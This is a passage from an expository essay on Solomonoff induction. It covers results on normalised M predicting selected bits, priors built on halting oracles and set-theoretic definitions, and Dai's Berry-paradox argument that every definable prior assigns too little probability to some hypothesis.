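Suppose the scientists buy a second box and ask it each question right after asking the first box. If the boxes are reliable, each answer appears twice in the record. An agent may have no good way to predict the first copy, but the second should be easy. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether a universal prior learns a computable pattern like this when the rest of the sequence is arbitrary.

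They proved that normalised M, which rescales the two predictions at each step to add up to 1, does learn it. Their theorem covers any total program that, after each record, either predicts the next digit or declines to predict. If all of the program's predictions on a sequence are correct, and there are infinitely many of them, normalised M's probability for the digits it predicts approaches 1. The proof compares the correct next digit with the wrong one:

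1. Consider all the ways in which a universal machine can print the record so far followed by the wrong digit.
2. The pattern identifies the wrong digit as a mistake, so a program can stop the machine as soon as it appears. This turns each way of printing the string into a program that prints exactly that string and halts.
3. M's probability for the wrong continuation is therefore at most a constant multiple of the probability that a random program prints that string and halts.
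4. Changing the last digit of a string barely affects this second probability, so it is about the same for the correct continuation.
5. Along any infinite sequence, the probability of printing the first n digits and halting becomes vanishingly small compared with M's probability for them. The wrong digit's share therefore approaches zero.

Without normalisation, M can fail on the pattern of repeated digits. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence on which M's probability for the second copy does not approach 1, because M keeps assigning too much probability to machines that stall. M's probability for the correct digit still stays above some positive constant on that sequence. They noted that other results about universal prediction generally do not depend on normalisation.

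Step 5 relies on a theorem that its discoverers had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, pointed this out and reported that they could find no public proof of the theorem. They gave an independent proof that normalised M learns the pattern, using a game between two players who gradually assign probabilities to strings. They measured the error at each selected digit by the probability that normalised M gives to the wrong value. The sum of the squares of these errors is finite, so the errors approach zero.

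However, the sum of the errors can be infinite. For some computable patterns, it can reach at least a constant times log N/(log log N)² over N digits. For a pattern whose program has k bits, the bound on the sum of squared errors grows exponentially with k, while the usual bound for a fully computable sequence is proportional to k. A simple pattern can therefore be much harder to learn when it occurs within unpredictable data.

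Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to distinguish black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule may be simple, but predicting the films would require an extremely complicated model. They describe a version of M that treats the films as given and predicts only the labels. Its total error is at most k × ln 2 plus a constant.

The same approach works if the scientists choose their own questions for the box. Each hypothesis about how many of the first 2²⁰ programs halt supplies answers about all of those programs, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. This version of M would lose at most 28.7 bits plus a constant on any series of questions about these programs.

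The question remains open for patterns that only partial programs can detect. For example, a program can confirm every correct "halts" answer but not every correct "never halts" answer. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem fails for partial programs in general, but they proved it for a partial program that always gives a result on the records that occur. Suppose the sequence contains programs that all halt, each followed by the first digit of its output. Normalised M learns to predict these digits, although no program can tell in general which programs halt.

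### Richer languages

Adding hypothesis B to the mixture lets the agent believe in this one box, but the aliens might have others. Dai considered replacing the programs in a universal prior with programs that can consult a halting oracle. The new prior gives positive probability to the original box, but zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle. A prior built on a stronger oracle likewise gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for programs with that oracle.

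Another possible repair is to give a programming language an operation that tests whether a series of outputs eventually settles. This operation can serve as a halting oracle. For any program n, we can write another program that switches its output between 0 and 1 until n halts and then leaves it fixed, so its output settles exactly when n halts. The test is also stronger than a halting oracle. By the limit lemma, a program with a halting oracle can decide only what an ordinary program can decide in the limit, and Schmidhuber proved that no ordinary program can decide, even in the limit, whether an output settles.

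The test cannot apply to every program in the enlarged language, because Schmidhuber's argument would then produce a program for which the test gives the wrong result. We can avoid this by arranging programs in levels and letting each test only programs at lower levels. The language then describes every set in the arithmetical hierarchy, but it still cannot describe a box that reports which sentences of arithmetic are true.

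Dai proposed skipping all these levels and weighting hypotheses by the length of their definitions in set theory. If the alphabet has n symbols, a definition of length l contributes 1/nˡ. These weights add up to at most 1 if no definition is the beginning of another. This prior gives positive weight to halting boxes and to boxes that report truth in arithmetic. But it gives probability zero to a device that reports whether any given statement of set theory is true, because, by Tarski's theorem, no formula of set theory defines that device's answers. Dai considered such a device very unlikely but not impossible.

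It is also unclear how an agent would use this prior. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a web post that collects several of these objections, asked whether the definition "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" adds to the probability of 0 or of 1. The reply was that it adds to whichever number is correct, and that an agent not knowing which one is similar to it not knowing M's exact values. Agents already must make decisions that depend on unsolved mathematical problems, so a general method for handling that uncertainty might work here too.

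The comparison with M is only partly convincing. A program can approximate M from below, but no program can produce guesses that converge to the set-theoretic prior, because that prior's values depend on truths outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

Demski suggested that an agent could use a theorem prover to approximate part of a richer prior, counting a description only after proving it acceptable. But if the agent's whole procedure is computable, so are its actual predictions, and M matches them up to a constant. Demski concluded that his search for a better prior was at best a search for additional properties, such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle when there is enough evidence for one.

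### What every definable prior neglects

Dai also made a general argument against universal priors, adapted from Berry's paradox. Let P be any definable assignment of probabilities to whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number whose probability is below 1/3↑↑↑3. Here 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one before. Once we have defined P, we need only a few more words to define x. If numbers with short definitions should have a reasonable probability, the probability P gives x is far too low. Another prior could give this x a reasonable probability, but it would give too low a probability to a different number.

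A commenter on the web post objected that x has no short definition if the definition of P is long enough. This is true, but a prior could escape the argument this way only if its definition had about as many bits as the logarithm of 3↑↑↑3. That logarithm is itself a power tower almost as tall, so nobody could write down such a prior.

Demski asked whether the argument depends on the assumption that shorter descriptions deserve more probability. Dai replied with a version that uses only dominance, the requirement that a universal prior be at least a fixed positive multiple of every other prior in its class:

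1. For each n, find the smallest number whose probability under P is less than 1/3↑↑↑n.
2. Define a new prior P′ that gives this number probability 1/3ⁿ.
3. For all other numbers, let P′ be a fixed multiple of P, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For n = 2, P gives the number a probability of less than 1 in 7.6 trillion, while P′ gives it 1/9, more than 847 billion times as much. The ratio grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. Dai noted that P′ is definable at most one level above P in Tarski's series of languages, each of which can define truth for the one below.

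This is consistent with M dominating every lower semicomputable semimeasure, because the new prior is not in that class. Identifying the smallest number whose probability is below some threshold requires knowing that its probability will never rise above the threshold, and an approximation from below does not show this. Like Putnam's diagonal argument, Dai's construction shows that a prior can be universal only for a limited class.

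Some replies questioned whether x deserves more probability. Solomonoff's theory doesn't treat the definition of x as a description, because nobody can compute x from it. A commenter on the web post thought the example was a better argument that x *ought not* to have a higher probability, however short its definition. The answer was that we can't be certain physics is computable, and uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. The argument therefore depends on how seriously one takes the possibility of such a device. Demski had similarly questioned whether description length alone should determine a hypothesis's probability, though he did not think this was necessarily the best objection.

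Another reply was that a device that reports all truths is inconceivable. If it answered every question about the universe that contains it, someone could ask whether it will answer "no" to that question, and neither answer would be correct. But Dai's device only has to answer questions about set theory, which do not refer to the device. The commenters then discussed whether second-order logic could describe the device relative to some chosen model of set theory, and did not agree.

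One commenter suggested that if such a device existed, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. Scientists could do this after finding the device, but a Bayesian agent changes its probabilities only by conditioning on evidence. Dai had already noted that such an agent isn't supposed to replace its prior, and conditioning can never raise the probability of a hypothesis above zero if the prior sets it at zero.

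The argument applies to every definable prior, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another, and it doesn't show that people have a better prior than M. Someone who gives the aliens' claim a small positive probability has assigned a probability to a sentence. To do this for a device that reports truth in set theory, they need a richer language with a word for "true" and some axioms about it, such as that a sentence is true exactly when its negation is not, but they don't need a formula of set theory that determines every answer. They can reject the device if its answers conflict with the axioms, but they can predict an answer only when they have some other way to work it out.
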